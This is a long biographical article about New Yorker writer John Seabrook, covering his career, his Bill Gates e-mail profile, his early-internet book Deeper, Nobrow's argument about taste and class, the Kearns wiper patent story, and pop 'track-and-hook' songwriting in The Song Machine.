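# John Seabrook, New Yorker writer on technology, culture and music

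## Who is John Seabrook, and how did he come to write for The New Yorker?

John Seabrook (born January 17, 1959) is an American journalist and author. He has written for *The New Yorker* since 1989 and joined its staff in 1993. His subjects have included Bill Gates, MTV, psychopaths, the inventor of the intermittent windshield wiper and his own family's frozen-vegetable company. In October 2019 he published "The Next Word," an article about language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write by predicting the next word. He has also written five books, most of them about technology or the business side of popular culture.

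### Education and first jobs

Seabrook graduated from St. Andrew's School, a boarding school in Delaware, in 1976 and from Princeton University in 1981, then took an M.A. in English literature at Oxford. Simon & Schuster, which published his first book, gives these details in a note titled *John Seabrook*. The reference entry *Seabrook, John M., Jr. 1959-* adds that his Princeton degree was in English, summa cum laude, and that he was literary editor of the *Nassau Weekly*, a student paper. Salon's *John Seabrook* (2000) lists the same honors and Oxford degree. The information in such notes usually comes from the author, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than a university record, but nothing contradicts them.

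Seabrook's later work refers to a seminar from his Oxford years. In *Slumming with Rappers at the Roxy*, a review of Seabrook's second book for the London Review of Books, Hal Foster mentions this "traumatic seminar" in the early 1980s with Raymond Williams, the Welsh critic who helped found cultural studies. The field gives television and advertising the kind of attention that scholars had kept for literature. Seabrook later called himself a "hegemonoculous" in memory of the seminar, presumably a play on "hegemony," a common term in the field. Foster also describes him as a Princeton graduate who had long dreamed of writing for *The New Yorker*.

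Seabrook tentatively traces his wish to be a journalist to his mother. He told the podcast Plutopia News Network (2025) that she was a reporter from South Dakota who wrote a column of profiles for a wire service in New York. She covered Grace Kelly's wedding in Monaco, met his father on the ship going over, and stopped working when she married. Seabrook suspected that she regretted stopping, and that he was "sort of unconsciously" making up for it. She encouraged his journalism but never wanted him to write about the family.

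Seabrook began by writing about business, an unexpected start for someone with two literature degrees. He was a senior writer at *Manhattan, inc.*, a monthly that profiled the rich and powerful of New York's business world. The publisher D. Herbert Lipson launched it in September 1984 with Jane Amsterdam as editor, and the next year it won the National Magazine Award for General Excellence. The reference entry puts Seabrook there from about 1983, but he more likely started in 1984 or a little later, since the magazine didn't exist before then. Time, reporting on a change of editor in 1987, called it "glossy, literate" and gave its circulation as 85,000.

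Amsterdam quit as editor in March 1987. She said she left over "church/state" differences (trade slang for the separation between a magazine's editors and its advertisers), because she had refused to cultivate the advertisers. Lipson told min (1996), a newsletter for the magazine business, that he still didn't know why she had left. Her successor was Clay Felker, the founding editor of *New York* magazine. *Manhattan, inc.* covered Wall Street money, and it struggled after the stock market crashed in October 1987. It stopped separate publication in July 1990 and merged with a men's magazine, *M*, which closed in August 1992. "The recession killed us," said Lipson, who had lost $20 million.

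Seabrook was also a contributing editor at *Vanity Fair*, Condé Nast's celebrity and society monthly. He does not seem to have enjoyed it. *'The New Yorker' Sells Out*, a 2000 *Village Voice* column with a mock index to his second book, includes the entry "gets Vanity Fair contract and is soon disgusted." He wrote for *Harper's*, *GQ*, *The Nation*, *The Village Voice* and *The Christian Science Monitor* as well.

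### From contributor to staff writer

Seabrook's first article for *The New Yorker* was "Invisible Gold," in the issue of April 24, 1989, when he was thirty. It is the first entry in *Stories*, a dated selection of his articles on his website, where he summarizes it as "what a contemporary gold rush looks like." The rush was around Battle Mountain and Carlin in northern Nevada, where mining companies were digging up gold in particles too fine to see.

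*The New Yorker Reporter and Nevada's 1980's Gold Exploration Boom*, a post by the geology blogger dle (2016), describes how Seabrook reported his article on the boom. Seabrook's article opens at the Owl Club, a restaurant, bar, casino and hotel in Battle Mountain. He spent time with prospectors, drillers, metallurgists and engineers, and heard about the 1961 discovery of the Carlin deposit from two geologists who could describe it firsthand, John Livermore of the Newmont mining company and Ralph Roberts of the U.S. Geological Survey. The blogger read the article when it came out and was still recommending it to younger exploration geologists twenty-seven years later. That is decent evidence of its accuracy, since people in a trade tend to be the first to spot a magazine writer's mistakes about it.

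Seabrook was also good at choosing figures that would strike a general reader. He reported that in the previous eight years miners had taken more gold from the Carlin Trend, as geologists call this belt of deposits, than came out of any of the famous American bonanzas, including California's in 1849. Cabinet (2013), an arts and culture magazine, quoted the comparison a generation later.

The next *New Yorker* article on his list is "The Flash of Genius," about the inventor of a windshield wiper, dated January 11, 1993. The list is only a selection, so he may have written for the magazine during the gap of nearly four years before it. He became a staff writer in 1993, which gave him a standing arrangement to produce articles for the magazine, whereas a freelancer sells them one at a time. A staff writer finds a subject, gets the editor to agree to it, reports it for weeks or months, and writes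 it up at a length that few other magazines would print. Seabrook's list has one to four long articles for every year from 1993 to 2013. He has also written short items for The Talk of the Town, the section at the front of the magazine. He could still write for other magazines, and the list includes one article from *Harper's* and two from *Vogue*, all later than 1993.

### The magazine under Tina Brown

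The editor who had published "Invisible Gold" was gone by the time Seabrook joined the staff. S. I. Newhouse, the owner of Condé Nast, had bought *The New Yorker* in 1985 and promised to change nothing. By 1987 it was losing $12 million a year, according to the London Review of Books, and Newhouse fired William Shawn, its editor for thirty-six years. Robert Gottlieb, who came from the book publisher Knopf, ran it for the next five years and changed fairly little. In the summer of 1992 he resigned over "conceptual differences" with Newhouse, as the Los Angeles Times' *Glitzy Tina Brown to Edit Venerable New Yorker* reported. Tina Brown replaced him, coming from *Vanity Fair*, where she had raised circulation from 259,000 to 930,000 with celebrity journalism and bold photography. The newspaper noted that some people likened her appointment to putting Hugh Hefner, the founder of *Playboy*, in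 charge of *National Geographic*.

Over six years, Brown let 79 staff members go and hired 50 new writers and editors. She made Richard Avedon the magazine's first staff photographer and ran more topical stories. Circulation rose from about 659,000 in the second half of 1992 to about 808,000 in the second half of 1997. The magazine still lost money, though less each year, with losses of about $17 million in 1995 and $11 million in 1997.

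The change that mattered most to writers was who chose the subjects. Shawn had let staff members pick their own. Brown, in The Village Voice's paraphrase of Seabrook, replaced an "auteur system" with a "studio system," film terms for whether the director or the company decides what gets made. Early on, Brown killed Seabrook's proposal for a process piece, an article that follows how something is done, about giant bluefin tuna. (His list of articles includes "Death of a Giant," on the bluefin tuna, in *Harper's* for June 1994, which is very probably the same piece.) He then turned to the entertainment business, with articles on MTV in 1994, *Star Wars* in 1997 and the music and film mogul David Geffen in 1998. By his own account, he found Brown's approach "very attractive" and wanted to please her.

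Seabrook's reporting on inventors and computers belongs to the Brown years as much as his show-business profiles do. "The Flash of Genius" and an article on a genetically engineered tomato both came out in Brown's first year, and his profile of Bill Gates followed in January 1994. There is little sign that she had to be persuaded to publish this work, so the story of a serious young writer who gave up writing about fish to write about moguls is a bit too neat.

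Most of what is known about Seabrook's life in that office comes from his book *Nobrow* (2000), which uses the magazine as an example of a culture that now ranks things by popularity and marketing instead of taste. Brown and her editors worked on the seventeenth floor, which one of them called "the killing floor," he recalled in a Q&A for Penguin Random House. When the director Steven Spielberg visited and asked to see the library, Brown thought it a wonderful idea but had to ask where the library was. By Seabrook's account, the magazine also held conferences with business leaders and courted its advertisers, breaking down the separation of editorial from advertising over which Amsterdam had left *Manhattan, inc.*

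It is unclear how far to trust the portrait. In an online discussion, *John Seabrook -- NOBROW*, Seabrook (2000) explained that he conceived the book around the time of the Geffen profile, near the end of Brown's editorship, and that "all the Tina stuff" came after that. While he was at one of the conferences he describes, he hadn't thought of writing about it. Much of the office material must therefore be memory, shaped afterwards to fit an argument. Foster found in the book an unsettled mix of "awe, affection and derision" toward Brown, and pointed out that half the chapters were reworked from articles Seabrook had written for her. This makes it unlikely that he was settling a score.

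Brown left in 1998, and David Remnick, one of the writers she had hired, succeeded her. Seabrook stayed and, according to the *About* page on his website, has been a staff writer "for more than three decades."

### Books and teaching

His books grew largely out of the magazine work:

- *Deeper* (1997), on his first two years on the internet
- *Nobrow* (2000), on marketing and the end of the old distinction between high and low culture
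- *Flash of Genius* (2008), a collection of articles about inventors
- *The Song Machine* (2015), on the producers and songwriters behind modern pop hits
- *The Spinach King* (2025), on the rise and fall of Seabrook Farms, his family's company in New Jersey

The last of these took the longest. *The New Yorker* ran his article of the same title in February 1995, thirty years before the book.

Seabrook has also taught narrative nonfiction (factual writing that uses scenes, characters and a plot) at Princeton, according to MUP's publisher's note *John Seabrook*. The reference entry gives his title there as Visiting Robbins Professor of Writing. Princeton University's *Ask, write, edit* (2014) describes the Robbins chair and two companion posts as one-semester appointments for working journalists, who each teach a writing-intensive seminar. John McPhee, a *New Yorker* writer of an older generation,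 had by then taught in the same program for forty years.

In an interview with the Plutopia News Network, Seabrook said that anyone who works at *The New Yorker* ends up thinking about narrative constantly. He called it a "weird formula." When the writer gets it right, he said, the story adds up to more than its parts and "clicks together and hums." For him, the hard part of *The Spinach King* was balancing memoir with reported history. Once he had started on the history, he did not much want to step into it himself.

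### How he describes his beat

Seabrook's account of what connects all this has shifted over the years. Salon described him in 2000 as writing about technology and popular culture and the "unsettled terrain" between them. The *Stories* page of his website calls invention, design, music and money "through lines" and gives the major theme as "the often fraught relationship between creativity and commerce." In *Writings*, another page of the site, Seabrook concedes that his topics don't suggest an obvious beat, then offers one: "They are full of engineers."

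Seabrook sorts the engineers he has written about by kind. Mechanical and structural engineers appear in "The Flash of Genius"; in "The Tower Builder," a profile of the man who engineered the World Trade Center towers; and in "Fragmentary Knowledge," about an ancient mechanical device from the bottom of the sea. His early articles about computers feature software engineers, and *The Song Machine* features what he calls "pop star engineers." "Ancient Library" and "The Next Word" feature machine-learning engineers. He writes that he is drawn back to people who are "brilliant, ambitious, and entrepreneurially inclined."

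This description of his fifty-odd articles is selective. The list on his website also includes articles on rowing, figure skating, psychopaths, the pros and cons of sleeping next to a baby, and several fashion designers. "Pop star engineers" is closer to a metaphor than a job title. Creativity and commerce describe more of the articles, including those on fashion designers, ticket scalping and PepsiCo's attempts at healthier snacks. He also identified engineers as a theme late. He cannot have written the description before "The Next Word" appeared in 2019, and he ends it by saying that *The Spinach King* "explains its origins – the men in my family."

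He connected the two themes in the Plutopia News Network interview. He said he had always been drawn to inventors, "particularly when there was like money at stake," and he saw inventing a catchy pop hook as the same kind of event as inventing a device. As a child he was very impressed by a clear plastic pouch that Seabrook Farms developed in 1956, which let cooks boil frozen vegetables without opening the packet. He grew up believing that his father had invented it, but the inventor was his uncle.

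## What did he report about computers, the early internet and inventors?

### Writing to Bill Gates

In the fall of 1993, Seabrook was working on a profile of Bill Gates, the chairman of Microsoft. Without telling anyone at the company, he e-mailed Gates to see whether he would answer. He introduced himself as the writer of the *New Yorker* article and asked what was unique about e-mail. Gates replied eighteen minutes later. They wrote to each other three or four times a week for about a month, and their correspondence appears throughout *E-mail from Bill*, published on January 10, 1994.

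Only about fifteen percent of American households owned a computer at the time, so Seabrook explained the customs of e-mail to his readers. Bill Gates never wrote "Dear" or "Yours," and an "&" at the end of a message meant "write back." Seabrook sometimes lay awake wondering whether he had mail. He thought that Gates's answers meant more because they were written down, but he couldn't tell whether Gates was bored, and the conversation had little chance to digress. When Seabrook asked whether there would one day be a Gates Foundation, Gates wrote that he would give away well over ninety percent of his money when he was old.

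Seabrook then had an hour with Gates at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. Gates was sarcastic about an antitrust question and giggled about his engagement, a subject Seabrook had been told to avoid. Seabrook credited their e-mail with loosening them both up. He guessed that people would get to know each other online first and then skip the polite formalities when they met. Benjamin Chambers reread the article years later for a blog about the magazine, and his post, *He was E-mail Before E-mail was Cool*, asked how this differed from exchanging letters before a meeting. One difference is speed, but Gates had another reason to reply quickly. Salon's *Deeper* (1997), a review of the book that grew out of the profile, pointed out that he answered because the request came from *The New Yorker*. Seabrook had named the magazine in his first sentence, so getting a reply in eighteen minutes is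 poor evidence of what e-mail would do for anyone else.

Seabrook also included criticism of Gates in the profile. He reported that Microsoft supplied eighty percent of the world's personal-computer operating systems and that the Justice Department was studying whether it was a monopoly, and he quoted an executive at a competitor who called Gates "truly dangerous." He made an arithmetic error about computing power, writing that if chips doubled in power every eighteen months, a year's computing would take fifteen minutes in twenty years' time, when the correct figure is about fifty minutes.

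### The telephone and the intelligent agents

The "information highway" was to be a network linking homes for messages, shopping and video, and the business world expected it to make its money mainly from shopping and video. Microsoft was spending a hundred million dollars a year on software for a box that would sit on top of the television. It planned to start with video rental and home shopping and use the income to pay for the rest.

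Seabrook thought this missed the point of the network, which was a new way of talking to other people. He compared it to the telephone. After the telephone was invented in 1876, people expected it to carry news, drama and music into the home. By his account, Americans took about twenty years to absorb the idea of using it for conversation, and Europeans took thirty. Telegraph executives didn't see a threat, because they assumed customers wanted a written record. When Western Union's president had the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's patent for a hundred thousand dollars, he is supposed to have asked what use the company could make of "an electric toy." Gates was closer to Seabrook's view than his company's plans suggest. He wrote that a phone with an "unbelievable directory" was a better analogy than television.

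Seabrook was right, and early, on the main point. Messaging other people became the ordinary use of the internet for most people who joined it in the 1990s. The businessmen were also right that shopping, banking and films would move onto the network, but they expected it too soon, and it happened mostly without the box.

At Microsoft he also heard a lot about "intelligent agents," programs that would learn a user's interests. At first they would be cartoon characters in the corner of the television screen, telling a viewer who followed Haitian politics that Haiti's president was on *Meet the Press*. Later they would filter what was on the network and pick out books, articles and movies. Seabrook himself predicted that as the agents improved, they would take over more and more of the work of stockbrokers, postal workers, travel agents, librarians, editors and reporters, and he wrote that while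 he was at Microsoft he "sometimes felt like prey."

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, called the forecast remarkably accurate in *Bill Gates's Prescient Internet Prediction*. He argued that social media platforms now do what the agents were meant to do, learning from people's behavior and choosing what to show them, though on phones instead of televisions. One of his readers objected that the cartoon characters did arrive, as Microsoft's Bob and Clippy, and were a joke. Both are right, since Newport was addressing what the agents would do and the reader was addressing the form they would take.

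But Newport stops quoting just before the sentence about jobs, a bolder prediction that is harder to assess. Travel agents and stockbrokers lost a great deal of business to websites that customers operate themselves, which are not agents in Microsoft's sense. The ranking software Newport describes took over part of editors' work, deciding what people read first. The prediction had no basis for reporters until programs could write. During the correspondence, Seabrook briefly wondered whether an assistant, or even an intelligent agent, was writing Gates's messages, though no software in 1993 could have kept up that exchange.

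### "My First Flame"

Seabrook had printed his e-mail address in the article. On the morning it reached the newsstands he found 29 messages waiting, and within three weeks he had 396, almost all from strangers. He also received eight phone calls, seven letters and one fax in that time. He gave these figures in a short follow-up in the February 7, 1994, issue, which Chambers quotes. He was thrilled at first, then overwhelmed, and finally found he liked writing e-mail more than getting it.

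Some of the mail was abusive. Simson Garfinkel, a technology columnist for the Boston Globe, says in *Taking a byte into books* (1997) that the abuse came from two journalists who were working on a biography of Gates. People online called sending such messages "flaming." Seabrook told the public-radio program *Fresh Air* that he had never received anything like it. He came to fear that the senders had infected his computer with a "worm," a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Marek Kohn, who wrote about the internet for the Independent on Sunday, called the fear irrational in *Technofile* (1997).

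In "My First Flame," his article about the experience, Seabrook described the computer networks as a lawless frontier. The article appeared in the May 30, 1994, issue, according to the summary of his *Fresh Air* interview, *Terry talks with New Yorker writer JOHN SEABROOK* (1994). The program followed the interview with a response from Stewart Brand, who had founded the WELL, a computer conferencing system in the San Francisco area, and the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a counterculture directory of tools and books. Many journalists belonged to the WELL, and Seabrook was soon spending much of his time there.

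Another member, the San Francisco Examiner critic Scott Rosenberg, published a rebuttal that October. Rosenberg's *Flame Tempered* (1994) argues that flaming is no more normal online than death threats are on voice mail. Rosenberg had first posted on the WELL to answer a man who wanted the Examiner's film critics shot, and the man apologized at once. Rosenberg reasoned that people in a public forum can't talk behind anyone's back for long, because the target is likely to turn up, and that most people find it hard to be vicious to someone who is listening. This happened with Seabrook, whose article WELL members had been picking apart. They grew more thoughtful, and even friendly, once he joined the discussion.

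The argument is a good one about forums, but Seabrook's abuse came by private e-mail, where there are no bystanders. Rosenberg says only that e-mail is no more likely to carry abuse than older private media. Gates came closer to the problem in one of the messages Seabrook printed, where he wrote that e-mail is a bad way to get mad at someone "since you can't interact."

The numbers support Rosenberg on how common flaming was. Kohn counts "a couple" of abusive messages among the hundreds Seabrook had received. Kohn found that readers who wrote by e-mail were kinder than those who sent letters, because e-mail takes so little effort that people will use it just to say they liked something. He also thought that much of the offense people took came from messages that were merely short.

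### Two years online

*Deeper: My Two-Year Odyssey in Cyberspace* came out in February 1997, three years after the Gates profile, and incorporated both articles. It begins with a disk from CompuServe, a commercial online service, and moves through e-mail, bulletin boards, discussion groups, live chat and the World Wide Web to Seabrook's own home page. Garfinkel reports that Seabrook pretended to be a woman, met some of his online friends in person and alienated his wife. He tried cybersex while she looked over his shoulder. He also became a co-host of the WELL's conference on books, and his mother came online and sent him a misspelled plea to come home for Thanksgiving.

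He set out intending not to be cynical, and hoped the medium might help end prejudice because nobody could see a correspondent's age, sex or race. But in a passage that Spike Magazine quotes, he wrote that people found ways to be "just as cliquish and exclusionary as they ever were." He learned to back away from arguments and make a show of submission to whoever dominated a discussion, and he started using smiley faces, which he had thought he would never do. The Web also disappointed him, and he saw it as billboards spoiling the view. Kohn replied that online art would need the commerce to survive, much as art films need Hollywood.

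By the end he no longer believed in the "utopian promises" of the technology, because he had spent too many hours in quarrels that five minutes face to face would have settled. He thought it could bring people together but had an "equal capacity for driving them apart." He still advised using it, because most people would not be able to refuse it. "It's not progress, but it's movement of some kind," he wrote. That assessment holds up better than most writing about the internet from 1997, and better than his own hopes of three years before.

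The most considered review, in Salon, called the book probably the best attempt so far by a general-interest writer to give offline readers a full and enjoyable picture of online life. It praised his analysis of how free-speech ideals can lead people to "behave like creeps." Its main complaint was that he didn't explain why New York publishing had taken so long to notice the internet, or why people online distrusted the press so much. It said only a *New Yorker* writer could explain these things, while anyone could log on to the WELL. Seabrook wrote about life inside the magazine in his next book, *Nobrow*. Some of the hostility he met on the WELL was probably envy. The review reported that when he announced his contract there, rumor put the advance at six figures, and members began calling large sums of money "Seabrook units."

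Several other reviewers were harsher. Seabrook had modeled himself on Francis Parkman, the historian who wrote *The Oregon Trail*. Kirkus Reviews' *Deeper* found this misguided because a reader could repeat Seabrook's adventures in "one good night on America Online." It considered the *New Yorker* material the best part and the rest padding. Publishers Weekly's *Deeper* suggested *Shallower* as a better title. Dan Parslow's *Web Head*, in the Tucson Weekly, objected that the book presents the people Seabrook met only as helpful or hostile to him. One WELL member had already told Seabrook that he wrote in a "self-centered way," and he had gone out to walk off his rage. The Irish Times' *Nerdish wanderings on the Net* compared the book to an overgrown home page. Time was friendlier, praising the book for staying down-to-earth when most "wired" writers took a lofty view.

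Parslow's charge is hard to rebut, and Seabrook's long agonizing over a couple of rude messages supports it. But the complaint that readers could see all this for themselves no longer holds, because nobody can now log on to the internet of 1995. In a note on the book, NYU Journalism treats it as a historical document. A diary that records every small embarrassment is more useful for that purpose than the theories Publishers Weekly wanted.

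### The man who invented the intermittent wiper

A year before the Gates profile, Seabrook wrote "The Flash of Genius," about Robert Kearns, an engineer and Detroit professor who gained much less from his ideas than Gates did. Kearns grew up in awe of the Ford Motor Company. He told Seabrook that an inventor who wanted to reach people invented for the car industry, according to The Hustle's *The epic, decades-long battle between Ford and a small-time inventor*.

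On his wedding night in 1953, a champagne cork nearly blinded Kearns in one eye. After that, the steady beat of windshield wipers bothered him, and in the early 1960s he thought of making them pause between wipes, as an eyelid does between blinks. He built the system from off-the-shelf electronic parts. According to Scientific American's *Intermittent Windshield Wipers*, Kearns demonstrated the wipers to Ford and ended up revealing how they worked. Ford decided not to buy them from the company that had licensed his rights, and later introduced its own system. In 1976 Kearns took a commercial wiper apart, concluded that the design was his, and had a breakdown.

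He sued Ford in 1978 and later Chrysler, sometimes acting as his own lawyer with several of his children as staff. The Ford case took twelve years to reach trial, partly because he kept refusing to settle. Meanwhile, his wife left him, and in 1990 he spent five weeks in jail for not paying alimony, according to Invention & Technology's *The Windshield Wiper*.

A patent requires an invention that would not have been obvious to a person skilled in the field, and Ford argued that an electronic timer was the next thing any engineer would have tried. Ted Daykin, a former Ford engineer, makes this case well in Seabrook's article. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *A 1993 New Yorker story by John Seabook* (the misspelling is the blog's), he grants that Kearns's circuit was interesting and combined "a lot of different ideas," but asks, "How can you patent something that is in the natural evolution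 of technology?" The article's title comes from an older legal test for patents. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that a patentable device must show a "flash of creative genius," but Congress dropped the test in 1952 so that patient work could qualify as well as inspiration.

Juries found that Ford and Chrysler had infringed Robert Kearns's patents, and he received about $30 million in all. He later lost to nineteen foreign carmakers, and a judge threw out his suit against General Motors. The Lincoln Daily News, a small Illinois paper, reported that he spent nearly $8 million on legal fees and had once turned down $30 million from Ford alone. If so, holding out cost him money, though he cared more about the principle.

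The story became the film *Flash of Genius* (2008), with Greg Kinnear as Kearns, and Seabrook's collection of the same name came out at the same time. The book's publisher describes Kearns as fighting General Motors, Ford and Chrysler and eventually prevailing, but he prevailed only against Ford and Chrysler.

### Who owns an idea

The collection reprints fifteen *New Yorker* articles, on subjects that include a seed bank, the Weather Channel, scrap metal and a robot designed to be lovable. In reviews that Seabrook reproduces on his website, Publishers Weekly noticed how often money drives the stories. Booklist thought the lone inventor "starts to look like a relic" by the time the reader gets to the genetically engineered tomato.

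The articles show who tends to profit from an idea, though they don't settle who ought to own it. Kearns had a patent, but he needed twelve years to get a single company to trial. In the 1994 profile, Gates did better despite inventing less. In 1976 he published an open letter to computer hobbyists, who then thought of programs as something to copy and share, telling them that "most of you steal your software." Four years later IBM needed an operating system. Gates bought one from another company for around $75,000 and adapted it. IBM let him keep the rights because it assumed that the money was in the machines. When Apple sued Microsoft for copying the look of its screen, a court ruled that copyright didn't cover it. Gates's detractors said that he had never invented anything. Seabrook agreed "in a sense," but added that one could say the same of Henry Ford.

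### *The Spinach King*

W. W. Norton, the publisher of *The Spinach King*, also likens Seabrook's grandfather to Ford, billing C. F. Seabrook as the "Henry Ford of Agriculture." C. F. took over his father's vegetable farm in southern New Jersey and ran it like a factory, with overhead irrigation and, from the 1930s, freezing plants that processed the crop within hours of picking. The company had a violent strike in 1934, and during the Second World War it recruited Japanese Americans from internment camps. C. F. sold the business out of the family in 1959, the year his grandson was born.

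When Seabrook says that the book explains his attraction to engineers, he is thinking mainly of this man, who was more a builder than a farmer. The explanation is plausible, and part of it dates back to at least 2008, when his collection included an article on his family's invention and its publisher traced his interest to the uncle behind the boil-in-bag vegetables. But the uncle is a more flattering relative than C. F., who had more in common with the companies Kearns sued because he owned the plant and other people did the work.

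## What do Nobrow and The Song Machine say about art made to sell?

### Taste as a stand-in for class

Seabrook's parents also passed on their tastes. His father had his suits made in Savile Row, and *The New Yorker* lay on the family's coffee table. As a boy, Seabrook assumed that growing up meant leaving pop for classical music. But after he heard Nirvana at thirty-one, he wrote in *Nobrow* (2000), his tastes began moving back toward pop. By the late 1990s, a concert by the Chemical Brothers, an electronic dance duo, moved him more than the opera did. In the book, he tries to explain how an educated man could now admit this without losing social standing.

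Seabrook sets out the argument most clearly in *Nobrow Culture* (1999), an article he reworked for the book. It argues that Americans disliked talking about class, so they talked about taste instead. They coined "highbrow" and "lowbrow" from phrenology, the pseudoscience of reading character from the skull, and used the words to rank each other as well as books and music. In England, birth already determined a person's rank, so Dickens could be both popular and respected. In the United States, anyone with enough money could buy a mansion, but a love of Arnold Schoenberg's difficult music took education and time, which made it a better sign of status. The system depended on a shared belief that commercial culture was worse, so television ranked below theater and factory-made furniture below handmade.

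Seabrook thought several changes had undermined this belief. Manufacturing improved, and by the late 1990s Pottery Barn and IKEA sold well-designed furniture that most people could afford, so owning good things no longer proved much. During his online discussion of the book, he also adopted a reader's point that television, magazines and websites had spread knowledge that only insiders used to have.

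Fashions had also started to travel upward. Walking up Broadway through SoHo, Seabrook passed ten-dollar T-shirts near Canal Street and ended at the high-fashion boutiques, where the designer Helmut Lang was selling a $200 T-shirt distinguished by its resemblance to one from the Gap. White teenagers took to Tommy Hilfiger's clothes only after black teenagers in the cities had begun wearing them.

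In the resulting culture, which Seabrook calls Nobrow, people who say they like something are describing themselves more than judging its quality. They gain status from unexpected combinations, such as a preppy who likes rap, and they have to keep changing their tastes because a taste loses its value once everyone shares it. People still rank things, but by how much attention they are getting, or "the Buzz." Elite taste also survives, but Seabrook told his online readers that it is "no longer universally recognized as elite."

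Seabrook ends the article with a joke at his own expense. He can't decide whether a video at the Guggenheim was art, or whether a $299 coffee table was in good taste, so he turns to tomatoes, which he knows from growing up in southern New Jersey. He chooses a Jersey tomato over a Belgian one, and it turns out to be a gluey supermarket tomato.

### MTV, *Star Wars* and the magazine

Seabrook's evidence comes mainly from people who sold culture for a living. In 1994 he spent time with Judy McGrath, the president of the music-video channel MTV, which he describes in a passage reprinted in The Awl's *Future Foretold*. MTV suited his argument because a music video is both a program and an advertisement for a record. The channel's middle-aged executives also took their lead from teenagers. Seabrook admitted that they celebrated youth because it sold CDs, but he also envied young people's openness.

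Seabrook reported on the *Star Wars* business in more detail in *Why is the Force Still With Us?* (1997), which describes a meeting of almost six hundred people for the companies licensed to make *Star Wars* goods. The three films had taken about $1.3 billion at the box office and more than $3 billion in licensing fees, although there had been no new one since 1983. George Lucas had given up an extra $500,000 for directing the first film in exchange for the merchandising and sequel rights, a trade Fox's executives found laughable at the time. He built his ranch in California as a refuge from Hollywood's greed. He told Seabrook that at eighteen he had sworn to his father, who owned an office-supply store, that he would never be president of a company, and that he guessed he "got outwitted."

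Seabrook's third case was his own magazine. He shows how it used to work by describing how he got the assignment for "Invisible Gold." In 1987 he sent the editor, Robert Gottlieb, two of his articles and a one-page proposal. Gottlieb offered to pay for him to go to Nevada for as long as he needed, set no deadline, and promised him "a lot" of money whether or not the magazine used the piece. Under Tina Brown, by contrast, writers interviewed celebrities in front of an audience of advertisers.

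*The New Yorker* is better evidence than *Star Wars* that taste had lost its authority. Few people had ever counted *Star Wars* as high culture, so its sales show only how profitable marketing had become. But *The New Yorker* had attracted advertisers by keeping its distance from celebrity and hype. When it went looking for Buzz, or when a Guggenheim official told the *Times* that the museum was "in the entertainment business," something had changed among the people who used to rank culture.

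Seabrook liked the energy of the change and its lack of snobbery. But he also followed Radish, a rock band with a fourteen-year-old singer whom record companies courted as the next Kurt Cobain and then dropped. This left him thinking that Nobrow depended on adults exploiting children.

### Hal Foster's objections

In his September 2000 review of *Nobrow* for the London Review of Books, Hal Foster objected most strongly to the book's treatment of class. Seabrook implies that class divisions disappeared along with the cultural distinctions that marked them, and that everyone now shops in the same "Megastore," only in different aisles. Foster replied that half the people on the planet had never used a telephone. He also doubted that any of this was new, since the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer had described a "culture industry" more than fifty years earlier. He thought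 Seabrook, who had mostly interviewed executives, mistook their view of the world for the world itself and "needs to get around more."

*Nobrow* partly answers the question of class, though the answer works against its thesis. On Seabrook's walk up Broadway, prices rise block by block even as the styles converge, so money still separates the shoppers. He also paraphrases Brown's view that the old hierarchy of taste was a disguised hierarchy of power. Foster is right on this point, because if Brown's view is correct, Seabrook should have asked who held the power now, and he didn't.

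Seabrook has a better case that his argument was new. Three months before the review appeared, he told his online readers that he was writing about how audiences receive culture, not how artists make it. Adorno and Horkheimer described mass entertainment when educated people could still look down on it, as the two of them did, but by the 1990s many educated people had stopped doing so.

Salon (2000) asked whether Seabrook was just saying that lowbrow had won. He nearly says so, but if museums exhibit lowbrow culture and rich people pay extra to dress in it, it no longer marks anyone as low. The A.V. Club liked *Nobrow* for finding a sensible position between the complacency of the old New Yorker and the emptiness of the new one. Boston Review was less patient, and complained that Seabrook tried on ideas like clothes and never explained what he enjoyed in the rap he said he liked. The book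 does lack that explanation. Fifteen years later he wrote *The Song Machine*, which is about particular songs and how people make them.

### How track-and-hook works

*The Song Machine: Inside the Hit Factory* (2015) starts with a song that bewildered Seabrook, Flo Rida's 2009 hit "Right Round." *Bliss Points*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes his description of its "jackhammer beats." He heard such songs while driving his son to school. Seabrook realized how little he knew about the people behind the music when his son remarked that one producer had made four hits by four very different stars, Christopher Carroll recounts in *Rihanna’s Svengali’s*. Seabrook gave Kirkus Reviews a different account of the book's origin, saying that a colleague at *The New Yorker* had steered him toward an article on the production team Stargate, who led him to the songwriter Ester Dean.

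Traditionally, a composer and a lyricist wrote a song together, and someone else handled the recording later. Seabrook told WNYC's *How to Make a Pop Hit (Just Add Hooks!)* that production now comes first. A producer makes several backing tracks and sends them to multiple melody writers to get several possible songs from each track. He calls this method "track-and-hook," and its main advantage is speed.

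"Rude Boy," a number-one hit for Rihanna in 2010, shows the division of labor. Stargate, the Norwegian duo of Mikkel Eriksen and Tor Hermansen, produced it. Paul Tingen (2010) credited them with 21 American top-ten hits in four years in *The Stargate Writing & Production Team*. Tracks like theirs have drums, chords and a distinctive sound, but no tune for the singer. A topliner supplies the tune and most of the words, and on this song that was chiefly Dean.

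Seabrook watched Dean do this work at another session. She stood in the recording booth with a list of phrases on her phone. In the scene that The Nation's *It’s an Old Trope, but How Well Does the Factory Model Explain Pop Music?* quotes, she began with "na-na-na and ba-ba-ba" and moved on to scraps of language from the phone, listening for a hook, a short, memorable phrase.

A hit needs a hook every seven seconds, according to the publisher's summary of *The Song Machine*. That comes to thirty in a song of three and a half minutes, counting repeats. The producers make no set number of attempts and keep what works, and the singer and her record company choose from the demos offered to them. After she records her part, engineers may assemble the vocal from dozens of takes, according to the blog Farnam Street. "Rude Boy" credits six writers, including Rihanna.

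Sending tracks around can leave two singers with similar backing. In 2009 Kelly Clarkson complained that the producer Ryan Tedder had given her song "Already Gone" much the same backing as Beyoncé's "Halo." Tedder denied it, but many listeners heard the resemblance.

### From Stockholm to Seoul

Seabrook traces the method to Denniz PoP, a Stockholm disc jockey who neither sang nor played an instrument. PoP built records from the beat up, as a DJ thinks of them, and had worldwide hits in the early 1990s with the Swedish group Ace of Base. The rock critic Robert Christgau agreed that the method became a system with PoP, though he saw hints of it in the "song doctors" of the mid-1980s and in hip-hop producers' beats.

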